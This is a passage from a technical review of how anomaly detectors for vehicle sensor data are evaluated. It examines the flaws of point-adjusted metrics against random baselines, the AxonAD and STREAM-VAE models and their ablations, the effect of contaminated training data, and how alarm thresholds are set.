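t_p is the first flagged step and t_gt is the first anomalous one. If the detector misses the fault, t_p is the last step of the recording, so a miss counts as the longest possible delay. The absolute value makes an early alarm count as a positive delay, so it can't cancel out a late one in the average.

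This design makes the average a poor measure of how quickly the detector reacts to the faults it finds. Suppose ten recordings of 1,200 seconds are faulty from the start, and the detector finds six of the faults after 60 seconds each and misses the other four. The average delay is (6 · 60 + 4 · 1,200)/10 = 516 seconds, of which the misses contribute 480.

The third metric, root-cause precision, tests whether the alarm points to the right channel. For each alarm, the team compares the channel that contributed most to the anomaly score with a list of channels that the fault affects. For a wrong wheel diameter, the list contains only the vehicle speed. The metric is

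root-cause precision = alarms with a real fault and the right channel / all alarms

Precision that also requires the detector to identify the right channel can't exceed ordinary precision, because a false alarm has no right channel to identify. The team used all three metrics to find out how much training data TeVAE needs. The model's threshold was the highest anomaly score on a set of unlabelled recordings, so less data usually meant a lower threshold.

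| Training and validation data | Precision | Recall | Average delay | Root-cause precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.11 | 0.83 | 321 s | 0.07 |
| 8 hours | 0.26 | 0.80 | 299 s | 0.16 |
| 64 hours | 0.76 | 0.66 | 371 s | 0.61 |
| 512 hours | 0.92 | 0.57 | 418 s | 0.63 |

With eight hours of data, the detector has the shortest average delay, but about three quarters of its alarms are false, so the delay is meaningful only alongside precision. With 512 hours, 92% of alarms are genuine, but only 63% of all alarms also name the right channel, so roughly a third of the genuine alarms would send an engineer to the wrong place first. The setting quoted earlier, which found 65% of faults with 6% of its alarms false, had a root-cause precision of only 0.48 and used the threshold that worked best on the labelled test data. With the threshold from unlabelled data, it found 62% of faults, and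 5% of its alarms were false.

These metrics suit test-bench data better than road data. They require separate recordings, each with at most one fault, and any fault must last until the recording ends. The team states that they don't apply when the process continues after an alarm. They would suit a self-driving car that pulls over at the first alarm. If the car keeps driving, a loose connector can cause a fault that comes and goes several times in one trip, and the metrics would count only the first alarm.

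## Can a detector with no skill get a high score?

A detector has no skill if its scores carry no information about where the anomalies are. Such a detector should rank last under a sound metric, but it often ranks first under point adjustment. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) gave every time step a random anomaly score between 0 and 1 and compared these scores with seven neural detectors on five public data sets. In the table, PA-F1 is the F1 after point adjustment, and plain F1 counts single time steps.

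| Data set | Random, PA-F1 | Best of seven, PA-F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best of seven, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (NASA rover) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (NASA satellite) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

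The random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five data sets. Their plain F1 is about what a detector would get by flagging every step. In MSL, for example, 10.5% of the test steps are anomalous, so flagging everything gives a precision of 0.105, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.190. The best real detector reached only 0.217 on MSL, and point adjustment raised that score to 0.903.

Kim and colleagues also tested the simple baseline mentioned earlier, the size of the readings, but computed it over a whole window. Its plain F1 was 0.781 on SWaT, higher than four of the seven detectors, and 0.239 on MSL, higher than all seven.

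### Why a few random flags are enough

Suppose a detector flags each step with probability q, independently of the other steps. It misses an anomaly of L steps only if it flags none of them, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − q)^L. The anomalies in the Mercedes-Benz recording on which Özer and colleagues tested AxonAD have a median length of 108 steps. If the detector flags 2% of steps at random, the chance of hitting such an anomaly is

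1 − 0.98^108 ≈ 0.89

Point adjustment then counts all 108 steps as found, so recall rises from 0.02 to about 0.89. Precision also rises, because the extra steps all count as true positives. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) writes precision in terms of recall and prevalence, and for random flags the formula becomes

precision = recall · γ / (recall · γ + q · (1 − γ))

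where γ is the prevalence, the share of steps that are anomalous. The table applies both formulas to data with a prevalence of 5%, using a value of q close to the best for each length.

| Anomaly length | Steps flagged | Recall after adjustment | Precision after adjustment | PA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 108 steps | 2% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
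| 5,000 steps | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Without the adjustment, precision would be 0.05 in every row. Longer anomalies help the random detector because it needs fewer flags to hit them and each hit adds more true positives. Kim and colleagues proved that the score can approach 1 when anomalies are long, and noted that anomalies in the usual benchmarks last roughly 100 to 5,000 steps. The server data are the exception in their results, with an average anomaly length of 90 steps and a low prevalence.

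### Testing the replacement metrics

Researchers responded with stricter or more tolerant metrics, including PA%K, affiliation-F1 and the VUS family. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill can still score well on these metrics. The test used six benchmarks: the UCR archive (250 series), NAB (the Numenta data), PSM (only one series), and the SMD, SMAP and MSL data from Kim's experiment.

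Five kinds of generator produced the no-skill scores: independent random numbers, a random walk (a line that drifts up and down by chance), a single spike at a random place, regularly spaced spikes, and a constant. The first four ran ten times each on every series and the constant ran once, making 41 attempts per series. Lyu's reference was the best score among six real detectors, including Isolation Forest, LOF and PCA. The table gives the share of UCR series on which the best of N no-skill attempts reached at least 90% of that reference. VUS-ROC is like VUS-PR but uses the ROC curve.

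| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 | Median score of one random attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| VUS-PR | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.009 |

With a single attempt, random scores rarely come close to a real detector on any of these metrics. With 41 attempts, they almost always do on affiliation-F1, which is worse than point adjustment, where the figure is about 0.76. VUS-PR is much harder for random scores to do well on. On 131 series, the best no-skill attempt reached the 90% mark on VUS-ROC but not on VUS-PR, and the reverse never happened.

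Lyu attributes the difference between AUC-ROC and AUC-PR to the rarity of anomalies. In the UCR archive, the median share of anomalous steps is 0.34%, and a random detector's AUC-PR stays close to that share however often it runs. Its AUC-ROC averages 0.5 but varies a lot between attempts. Suppose a recording has 40,000 steps and one anomaly of 100 steps. A random walk changes slowly, so all 100 steps get nearly the same score, which may rank anywhere in the recording. In about one attempt out of ten, it falls in the top tenth, and AUC-ROC is then at least 0.9. The chance that this happens at least once in ten walks is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, close to the 0.60 that Lyu measured. But if the anomaly ranks exactly one tenth of the way down, 4,000 normal steps score above it, so precision never exceeds 100/4,100, or 2.4%, and AUC-PR is only about 0.01.

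Random alarms also score well on affiliation-F1, but for a different reason. They are scattered over the whole recording, so one of them is nearly always close to each anomalous step. *SimAD* (Zhong, Xi and colleagues, 2024) explains that they get an affiliation precision of about 0.5 and a recall of about 0.99, which gives an F1 of roughly 0.7. In its comparison of 15 methods, random scores ranked seventh on affiliation-F1, ahead of eight real detectors. The paper proposes rescaling precision so that 0.5 becomes 0. This is sensible, though it also widens the lead of the paper's own detector over the next best from about 3 points to about 21.

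VUS-PR protects less well against no-skill detectors when anomalies are common. On NAB, where the median prevalence is 10%, the best of 41 no-skill attempts reached the 90% mark on 25% of series for VUS-PR and 35% for range-based F1. Prevalence isn't the only factor, since the VUS-PR figure on MSL was only 9% with a prevalence of 6.6%. The strength of the real detectors also matters. On SMD, where they did best, no-skill scores reached the mark on 7% of series for affiliation-F1 and on none for VUS-ROC. The eight-channel Mercedes-Benz data with artificial faults have a prevalence of 8.94%, close to NAB's, so even VUS-PR results on such data need to be reported with a random baseline.

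Lyu argues that the results for large N matter because researchers often run a model from several random starting points and report the best run, which helps a weak detector in the same way as a random one. But the test exaggerates the effect for large benchmarks because it uses the best attempt for each series separately. A researcher who chooses one run for all 250 series gains much less, since good and bad luck average out. Vehicle studies often have only one test recording, so choosing the best run has the same effect as in Lyu's test. Özer and colleagues avoid the problem with AxonAD by reporting the average of four runs.

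### The AxonAD results against a random baseline

Fifteen of the 29 detectors compared with AxonAD have the same affiliation-F1 on the Mercedes-Benz recording, 0.680. They include methods as different as k-means, LOF, an autoencoder and TimesNet, and none of their scores varied between runs. Most likely, the evaluation software, which uses the labels to pick the best threshold for each detector, chose thresholds that flag practically the whole recording. That gives a recall of 1 and a precision slightly above 0.5, and a precision of 0.515 yields an F1 of 0.680. The median random attempt in Lyu's test also scored 0.68 on different data, probably for much the same reason.

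A score of 0.680 on this metric therefore shows no ability to locate anomalies. AxonAD's 0.715 is only 0.035 higher. COPOD, a statistical method that looks for readings in the extreme tails of the training data, scored 0.710, although its AUC-ROC of 0.433 is worse than guessing. The highest score, 0.752 for the forecaster TFTResidual, is better evidence of some skill but is still closer to 0.680 than to 1.

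PA-F1 separates the detectors more, but its ranking is hard to trust. LOF has an AUC-ROC of 0.543, barely better than guessing, yet its PA-F1 of 0.561 is higher than the 0.533 of both AxonAD and LSTMAD. A random detector would probably beat them all. Half of the 30 anomalies last about 108 steps or more, so anomalies make up at least 4% of the 40,000 test steps. If every anomaly lasted 108 steps and anomalies made up 4% of the test steps, flagging 2% of steps at random would give a PA-F1 of about 0.75. The real lengths range from 1 to 292 steps, which would change the figure somewhat, but long anomalies contain most of the anomalous steps and are the easiest to hit at random.

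Real detectors do worse than chance here, probably because their scores change slowly, as neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 steps. Their alarms therefore come in blocks, which touch fewer anomalies than the same number of independent random flags would. Lyu's results fit this explanation, since independent random numbers did best on PA-F1 among the no-skill scores.

The public TSB-AD suite, with its 180 multichannel series, shows the same disagreement on a larger scale.

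| Detector | PA-F1 | VUS-PR | AUC-ROC | Event-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2N2 | 0.876 | 0.323 | 0.740 | 0.603 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.658 | 0.115 | 0.506 | 0.361 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.627 | 0.424 | 0.744 | 0.528 |
| AxonAD | 0.698 | 0.493 | 0.825 | 0.600 |

M2N2, a neural detector, has the highest PA-F1 of the 30 methods, but its VUS-PR is much lower than that of AxonAD, which ranks only tenth on PA-F1. Anomaly Transformer has an AUC-ROC of 0.506 across the suite, so it ranks time steps no better than chance. Its PA-F1 is still higher than that of OmniAnomaly, which is clearly better on the other three metrics.

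M2N2 is less clear-cut. Its event-F1 is practically the same as AxonAD's, so it seems to find about as many anomalies relative to its false alarms, but to cover less of each one. Whether that makes it a worse detector depends on what the alarm is for.

### When one warning is enough

Some researchers still accept the idea behind point adjustment, that one alert per fault can be enough. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports PA-F1, noting that a single industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings, but acknowledges that the metric can overestimate performance. For example, if a car's steering sensor jumps by 2° and stays there, a detector that standardises each window separately may react only to the jump. Plain F1 counts the remaining steps as misses, even though the alert came when it was most useful.

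Kim and colleagues also point out that, in SWaT, some of the steps inside labelled anomalies look more like normal data than like the other anomalous steps. A detector that doesn't flag them may be right, and plain F1 would then underestimate the detector.

These arguments justify counting an anomaly as found after one hit, but not counting each of its steps as a true positive, because false alarms are still counted one step at a time. A detector that flags one step of a 108-step anomaly by luck and raises 108 false flags then has a precision of 50%, even though 108 of its 109 flags are false.

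Composite F1 avoids this because its precision is calculated from single steps without adjustment. For the random detector in the 108-step example with 5% prevalence, recall is still 0.89 but precision is 0.05, so the score is 0.09 instead of 0.78. Yang and colleagues got a similar result on artificial data and three public benchmarks, where random predictions averaged 0.092 on composite F1 and real detectors averaged 0.694. On PA-F1, the averages were 0.433 and 0.842. Their random PA-F1 score is lower than Kim's, probably because their random detectors flagged about as many steps as were anomalous instead of using the threshold that gave the best score.

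Another remedy is to keep the adjustment but apply it under stricter conditions. If a flag has to fall within the first ten steps of the anomaly, a detector that flags 2% of steps at random has a 0.18 chance of a hit, down from 0.89. If the detector has to flag 20% of the anomaly, as in a PA%K rule, it needs 22 of the 108 steps but would flag about two on average, so it almost never succeeds. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, random predictions averaged 0.155 on the delay-limited version and 0.077 on PA%K, while real detectors stayed above 0.7 on both. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a milder variant that credits only the steps after the first correct flag. It rewards early detection, but a random detector would still reach a recall of about 0.60 in the example.

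The two strict rules suit different uses. PA%K would reject a detector that flags only the first ten steps of a 108-step steering fault, although that might be all a car needs to switch to a backup sensor. The delay-limited version would accept it. The coverage that PA%K requires is more useful to a technician who wants to know from a recording how long the fault lasted.

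## Which abnormal readings do detectors miss?

A residual-based detector raises an alarm when the gap between the actual readings and its model's reconstruction or prediction is large. It misses a fault when the model reconstructs or predicts the faulty readings as well as ordinary ones. This happens when the model copies each channel independently, when it fails to separate fast changes from slow ones, or when the training data already contained the fault. A team from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences has proposed remedies for the first two problems.

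### Steering that no longer turns the car

Özer and colleagues built AxonAD to find coordination breaks, such as a steering command that no longer produces the expected lateral acceleration or a throttle position that no longer matches the engine's torque. They say vehicle faults typically appear this way, but they give no count of real faults to support the claim.

An autoencoder can miss such a fault if it reconstructs the faulty readings well, but in the earlier example of steering and lateral acceleration the poor reconstruction exposes the fault. At 54 km/h, a steering angle of 12° should produce about 1.2 m/s², and both channels read 1.2 after scaling. If the car is sliding on ice or its acceleration sensor is failing, the second channel might read only 0.2. Each value is ordinary on its own, but an autoencoder that compresses the two channels into one number can only rebuild pairs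 of equal values. The closest such pair is 0.7 and 0.7, so the squared residuals add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, ten times the example's threshold of 0.05.

The same autoencoder raises a false alarm on a healthy car at 108 km/h, where 3° of steering produces 1.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The scaled readings are 0.3 and 1.2, the network rebuilds both as 0.75, and the residual is about 0.4. Widening the bottleneck to two numbers stops the false alarm, but the network can then copy any pair of readings, so the residual on ice also drops to zero.

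A better solution is to add speed as a third channel and keep the two-number bottleneck, because speed and steering angle together largely determine the acceleration. But with 19 channels it is hard to know how many numbers are enough, and each extra number makes it easier for the model to copy faults. AxonAD's reconstruction part represents the 19 readings at each time step with 128 numbers, so it has no bottleneck, and AxonAD needs a second score.

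### Predicting what the network will attend to

AxonAD calculates its second score from the queries in the network's attention layer. Queries are the rows of the table Q in the attention formula. Each of the 100 time steps in a window has eight query vectors of 16 numbers, one for each of eight parallel attention heads. The network calculates the queries from all 19 channels at that step, so a new combination of readings changes them even if each reading is ordinary.

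In normal driving, each moment's readings largely follow from those just before, so a second, smaller network can learn to predict the next queries. Its input is delayed by one step, so it predicts the queries for step 50 using only steps 1 to 49. When the steering stops affecting the acceleration, the actual queries should differ from the predicted ones.

A prediction target that shifts with every training update would be hard to learn. AxonAD therefore takes the target queries from a slow copy of its encoder, whose weights θ′ follow the trained weights θ after each update:

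θ′ ← 0.9 · θ′ + 0.1 · θ

Training jointly minimises the reconstruction error and the mismatch between predicted and target queries. The mismatch covers only randomly chosen blocks of time steps, mostly late in the window.

To score a window X, AxonAD first computes the usual mean squared residual over its T = 100 steps:

d_rec = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖x̂[t] − x[t]‖²

The query mismatch averages over the N = 8 heads and only the last k = 10 steps:

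d_q = (1/(N·k)) · Σₕ Σₜ (1 − cos(q̂[h, t], q[h, t]))

q̂ is the predicted query and q is the actual query, which comes from the slow copy. Their cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, a prediction of (3, 4) and an actual query of (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, which adds 0.04 to the sum. An actual query of (6, 8) would add 0, because the two vectors point the same way and their lengths don't matter.

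The two scores have different ranges, so AxonAD puts them on a common scale before adding them:

rz(u) = (u − median(u)) / IQR(u)

S(X) = rz(d_rec) + rz(d_q)

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) come from normal training windows. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, d_rec has a median of 0.02 and an IQR of 0.01, and d_q has a median of 0.10 and an IQR of 0.04.

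| Window | d_rec | d_q | rz(d_rec) | rz(d_q) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spike in one channel | 0.080 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Steering and acceleration decouple | 0.025 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Mild fault | 0.045 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A threshold of 4 on S catches all three faults. Separate limits of 3 on each score would miss the mild one.

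The query mismatch may be largest when the relation between channels first breaks. After that, the predictor's input history includes the faulty readings. If the new relation is steady, the predictions may adapt to it, so a long fault would look abnormal only briefly. Deliberate manipulation that stays consistent with the vehicle's expected motion can also produce only a small residual.

### Results on one vehicle recording

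The team tested AxonAD on the 19-channel, 80,000-step recording used in the earlier comparison of metrics. The first half, used for training, contains no anomalies. The second half contains 30 anomalous intervals, which together cover the six fault shapes. Each interval affects between one and four channels, with a median of two.

AxonAD reached an AUC-PR of 0.285, compared with 0.128 for SISVAE, the next best of the 29 other detectors. On Event-F1, AxonAD scored 0.420 and the runner-up, LSTMAD, scored 0.255. Both leads are several times larger than the variation between the four training runs. The team chose every detector's settings using public data rather than the vehicle's labels, which makes the comparison fairer.

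Still, 0.285 is low, because it means that about 71% of the flagged time steps are normal, averaged over all levels of recall. The Event-F1 of 0.420 is also modest. The software appears to calculate it like composite F1, since five weak detectors tie at 0.086, close to the score that flagging every step would get under that rule. For example, finding 16 of the 30 faults with 35% of the flagged steps correct would give about 0.42.

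The other detectors missed far more. *ECoLAD*, a study of detectors on limited hardware by Özer and colleagues, apparently uses the same recording. Its length, channels and split match, and the simple histogram method HBOS scores 0.064 in both papers. In *ECoLAD*, 2.184% of all 80,000 time steps are anomalous, and the study uses an AUC-PR of 0.022 as the level of random guessing. The neural detectors USAD, TranAD and OmniAnomaly score about 0.041, almost twice that level.

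But if every anomaly lies in the second half, about 4.4% of the test steps are anomalous, and a random detector would have an AUC-PR of about 0.044. In that case, the three neural detectors do no better than guessing. Their AUC-ROC values in the AxonAD paper, between 0.459 and 0.470, are also below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 29 detectors that the paper compares with AxonAD, 14 have an AUC-PR of 0.050 or less. AxonAD's AUC-PR is about 6.5 times the chance level.

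The team attributes AxonAD's lead to coordination breaks, which it calls the dominant kind of fault in this recording. The scores of HBOS and COPOD, which judge each channel separately, fit that explanation. Their AUC-ROC values are 0.479 and 0.433, so they tended to rate anomalous steps as slightly more normal than the normal ones. However, the same pattern could arise if the faults happened to occur during quiet driving. The team also does not report results by fault type, so it is unclear whether AxonAD found the coordination breaks and missed the drifts, or the reverse.

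### Were the faults real?

The two papers don't make clear where the 30 anomalies came from. According to *ECoLAD*, the labels mark confirmed abnormal operation and come from fault events that the vehicle's diagnostic system logged. In the AxonAD paper, Özer and colleagues don't say whether anyone injected the faults, but the six fault types are the same ones the team injected into the 8-channel recordings for STREAM-VAE.

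The faults are unlikely to have occurred naturally. The second half of the recording, which lasts between 7 and 67 minutes at typical sampling rates, contains thirty separate faults in six neat shapes, while the first half contains none. The team may have provoked the faults deliberately or injected them.

The meaning of AxonAD's score depends on whether the faults were injected or labeled by the car's diagnostic system. Injected faults leave out the car's reaction, so they break the relation between channels more cleanly than real ones. If the labels come from the diagnostic system, they cover only faults that the car's built-in checks already catch, so the test can't measure whether AxonAD finds anything those checks miss.

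In either case, the result comes from one recording, which Mercedes-Benz has not published. The four training runs measure how much AxonAD varies with its random starting point, not how well it would do on another car or another set of faults. With only 30 intervals, adding or removing a few long faults would noticeably change the score.

### Which parts of AxonAD matter

The team removed or changed parts one at a time to find out what each contributes, using 20 public series from TSB-AD rather than the vehicle recording.

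| Variant | AUC-PR | Event-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AxonAD | 0.558 | 0.773 |
| Reconstruction score only | 0.511 | 0.656 |
| Query score only | 0.413 | 0.683 |
| Squared distance between queries instead of the cosine | 0.513 | 0.652 |
| No slow copy of the encoder | 0.534 | 0.722 |
| Prediction 25 steps ahead instead of one | 0.502 | 0.676 |
| Predicting keys instead of queries | 0.405 | 0.622 |
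| Predicting the network's hidden states instead of queries | 0.400 | 0.604 |

Reconstruction accounts for most of the detection performance on these series, and adding the query score raises AUC-PR by 0.047. Event-F1 rises more, by 0.117, so the query score seems to help mainly by finding additional faults or removing false flags around them. Using the squared distance removes the benefit, which suggests that the length of a query vector contains more noise than information.

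Using key prediction as the second score gives a lower AUC-PR than using no second score. AxonAD adds the two standardised scores with equal weight, so a poor second score makes the combined score worse than a good first score alone. An engineer without labelled faults couldn't tell this was happening.

The differences between variants are less certain than they look in the table. The team chose AxonAD's settings on the same 20 series, which favours the full version. The full version's score also varies between tests, even though all of them include the default settings. It is 0.558 in this comparison, 0.545 in a test of different prediction distances, and at most 0.537 in a test of different values of k. Removing the slow copy lowers the score by 0.024, which is about the size of this variation.

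A separate check suggests that the two scores detect different things. Their correlation was weak, with a median of 0.211 across the series. About 19% of anomalous windows had a high query mismatch but a low reconstruction error, and 9.5% had the opposite. A detector using only reconstruction error would probably miss most of the 19%. But the sum of the two scores beat the better single score in only 8 of the 20 series.

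These figures are weak evidence of how much the query score contributed on the vehicle recording. Pinet and colleagues showed that most anomalies in the public data sets are visible in a single channel, where reconstruction works well. On the vehicle recording, a plain autoencoder reached only 0.047, so the query score may have contributed much more there. Running AxonAD on that recording with the reconstruction score alone would have shown how much.

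### Spikes and drifts in the same window

The second kind of miss arises because a vehicle's signals change at very different speeds. A jab at the pedal produces a spike lasting a fraction of a second, while motor load and battery temperature change over minutes. Özer and colleagues argue in the STREAM-VAE paper that an ordinary variational autoencoder handles this badly because it represents fast and slow changes with a single sequence of compressed numbers, the latent sequence Z.

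If Z mostly follows the slow changes, the reconstruction smooths out spikes. Healthy windows with pedal jabs then have large residuals, so an electrical fault of similar size doesn't stand out. Alternatively, the decoder can raise its standard deviation σ until it covers the drifts it reconstructs poorly. This makes the detector less sensitive to all anomalies, because the same residual adds much less to the anomaly score when σ is large.

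STREAM-VAE separates the slow and fast parts with an exponential moving average, a baseline b that follows a signal h with a delay:

b[t] = λ · b[t − 1] + (1 − λ) · h[t]

The network learns λ, starting from 0.9. At that starting value, if h jumps from 0 to 10 for one step, the baseline b rises only to 1 and the difference h − b is 9, so nearly all of the spike goes into the fast part. If h instead rises from 0 to 10 by 0.1 per step over 100 steps, b reaches 9.1 and the difference is only 0.9, so nearly all of the drift goes into the slow part.

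The network applies this split to its internal signals, not to the raw readings. A recurrent encoder first turns the window into a series of features and the latent sequence Z, with 64 numbers per time step. Two attention branches then work side by side:

- The drift branch forms its queries and keys from the step-to-step changes in the features' baseline, and takes its values from a smoothed version of Z.
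- The spike branch forms its queries and keys from the difference between the features and their baseline, and takes its values from the difference between Z and its smoothed version.

A learned gate decides at each time step how much of each branch to pass on to the decoder.

The decoder keeps σ small in two further ways. For each channel, several small sub-networks called experts each produce a value, and the decoder mixes these values with weights that depend on the situation. When the car leaves the city for the motorway, the weights can shift from one expert to another, so σ doesn't have to grow to cover both. Two to four experts are usually enough. For brief events, the decoder also adds a correction r, which it calculates from the step-to-step changes in Z. It sets small corrections to zero so that only clear events are corrected.

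Training minimises

−log p(X | Z) + β · KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z)) + λ₁ · Σ|r| + η · max(H* − H, 0)

The first two terms are those of an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that a controller keeps adjusting β so that the decoder keeps using Z. The third term keeps the corrections r rare. The last term prevents one expert from dominating in every situation. It applies a penalty when H, which measures how evenly the decoder spreads its weights over the experts, falls below a target H*. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, as in other variational autoencoders.

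### What the separation achieved

The team tested STREAM-VAE on the 8-channel Mercedes-Benz recordings with injected faults. A random detector would have an AUC-PR of about 0.089 on these data. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation for AUC-PR.

| Detector | Type | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM-VAE | Variational autoencoder with slow and fast branches | 0.532 ± 0.030 | 0.755 |
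| Graph Deviation Network | Forecaster with a graph of channels | 0.498 ± 0.011 | 0.744 |
| TFT-Residual | Forecaster with attention | 0.479 ± 0.019 | 0.750 |
| MA-VAE | Variational autoencoder with attention | 0.451 ± 0.027 | 0.743 |
| SIS-VAE | Variational autoencoder that favours smooth output | 0.380 ± 0.030 | 0.753 |
| OmniAnomaly | Recurrent variational autoencoder | 0.346 ± 0.008 | 0.686 |
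| Isolation Forest | Random splits | 0.133 ± 0.003 | 0.610 |

STREAM-VAE has the highest score on both metrics and clearly beats the other variational autoencoders on AUC-PR. Its lead over the Graph Deviation Network is 0.034, about the standard deviation of STREAM-VAE's own score. Neither that network nor TFT-Residual separates slow from fast changes. A detector that forecasts instead of reconstructing therefore seems able to achieve much of STREAM-VAE's performance without that separation.

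The team's test of STREAM-VAE's separate parts weakens the case. The full model scored 0.309 in that test, far below its 0.532 in the main comparison, although the team describes both as results on the automotive data. A score of 0.309 would rank sixth among the 11 detectors in the main comparison. The team doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a change in training or settings.

In that test, removing STREAM-VAE's drift branch lowered its score substantially, to 0.254. Removing the spike branch lowered it by only 0.012, to 0.297. That is about half a standard deviation, so there is little evidence that the model needs a separate branch for spikes. Removing the mixture of experts lowered the score to 0.275, and removing the correction for brief events barely changed it, at 0.303.

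That last result may reflect a conflict in the design. The correction is meant to reconstruct harmless spikes well so that healthy windows keep low scores. But if it also reconstructs faulty spikes well, their scores fall too, and detection does not improve.

The team also measured how much each part of the network helps with each fault type by switching parts off, reconstructing windows containing that fault, and recording how much the error rose. The spike branch helped most with spikes, the drift branch helped most with variance jumps and flatlines, and both helped with correlation breaks. This test helps explain the network, but it measures how well each part reconstructs a faulty window, and reconstructing a fault well makes it harder to detect. Counting how many faults of each type the detector caught would have been more informative.

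### Faults that the model learned as normal

The third kind of miss occurs when the training data contain the fault. Neither AxonAD nor STREAM-VAE addresses this, because the team trained both on data without anomalies. Correia and colleagues found in their PATH experiments that detectors did better when trained on clean data, and concluded that the field needs methods that can handle contaminated data.

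How much a contaminated recording affects detection depends on the kind of model. Suppose that in 8% of the training windows, a faulty sensor reports only half of the true lateral acceleration. A linear model that predicts acceleration from steering angle fits one slope to all windows. If the cars with faulty sensors steer in the same way as the healthy ones, that slope will be 0.92 · 1 + 0.08 · 0.5 = 0.96, close to the correct value of 1. For a scaled steering angle of 1.2, the model predicts 1.15. A healthy car reads 1.2, which gives a squared residual of 0.002, while a car with the faulty sensor reads 0.6, which gives about 0.30, so the model still detects the fault.

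A flexible network can be a worse detector because it fits the training data better. It can learn that some windows show a full response to steering and others show half, and reconstruct both accurately. The faulty car's residual then drops towards zero. STREAM-VAE's experts let the model switch between city and motorway driving without raising σ, and they could learn a common fault in the same way.

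Detectors that compare new windows with stored ones can miss a fault after even fewer examples of it. If the score is the mean distance to the three nearest stored windows, three similar recordings of a fault are enough to make the next one look normal.

Contamination can also make the threshold too high, even when the model is sound. If the threshold is the highest score on a set of unlabelled recordings, as it was for TeVAE, one recording with a severe fault raises it to that fault's score, and the detector will miss every fault that scores lower.

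AxonAD has some protection here because it standardises the query mismatch with the median and interquartile range, which a few extreme values barely move. Suppose that 95% of the training windows have a mismatch spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.12, and 5% come from a fault and have a mismatch of 1.0. If AxonAD standardised with the mean (0.145) and standard deviation (about 0.196), a new fault with a mismatch of 0.5 would add only 1.8 to the anomaly score. With the median and interquartile range, it adds about 19. But this protects only the scale of the score. If the predictor has learned the faulty pattern from the 5%, the next fault of the same kind will produce a smaller mismatch.

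Rare and varied faults in the training data are the least harmful, since a model gains little by learning a spike that occurs once. Faults shared by many cars are much worse. If a software update shifts the battery current in every car, the faulty pattern is common and consistent, so a model trained on the fleet cannot distinguish it from how the car was designed to behave.

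## How many false alarms would a detector raise on the road?

At the false positive rates that papers usually report, a detector would probably raise dozens of false alarms an hour, and nearly all of its alarms would be false. Published scores don't reflect this because faults are far more common in test data than on the road. Many researchers also use the test labels to choose the threshold, and nobody has such labels for a car in traffic.

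### Thresholds from healthy driving

The simplest way to set the threshold is to run the trained detector on driving that engineers assume is healthy and take a high quantile of the scores. For k-means and the autoencoder in EngineAD, Hojjati and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores, so 5% of the training segments lie above the threshold. TeVAE, the powertrain detector, uses the highest score in a set of unlabelled recordings.

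Setting the threshold at a quantile of scores from healthy driving controls the false positive rate only if later healthy driving produces similar scores. Training data are a poor choice for setting it because the model has already fitted them. On new trips, more than 5% of a healthy truck's segments would probably exceed the 95th percentile of training scores. *DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds on separate recordings for this reason.

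Another method, described in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, is to guess what share of windows are anomalous and flag that share, choosing the windows with the highest scores. If the guess is 1%, the system flags 1% of windows even when the car has no fault.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated when conditions change. Zhong and colleagues point out that standardising the inputs doesn't solve this, because the relations the model has learned can change too. For example, a healthy car on snow turns less for the same steering angle, so the residual rises even though every channel stays within its usual range.

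### Extrapolating the tail

With 10,000 healthy windows, an engineer can't read off the score that only one healthy window in a million would exceed. Peaks-Over-Threshold (POT) estimates it by extrapolation. The engineer chooses a fairly high starting level u and fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which scores exceed it:

P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξ·y/β)^(−1/ξ)

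S is the anomaly score, y is the excess over u, β is the spread of the excesses, and ξ describes how slowly the tail dies out. Solving for the score that a healthy window exceeds with probability p gives the threshold:

z = u + (β/ξ) · ((p·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1)

Here n is the number of healthy scores and N is the number of them above u. Suppose 1% of the scores exceed u = 5, β is 1 and the engineer wants p = 0.0001. The threshold is 12.6 if ξ is 0.2 and 18.3 if ξ is 0.4. A modest error in ξ therefore changes the threshold a lot, and the engineer has to estimate ξ from the few scores above u.

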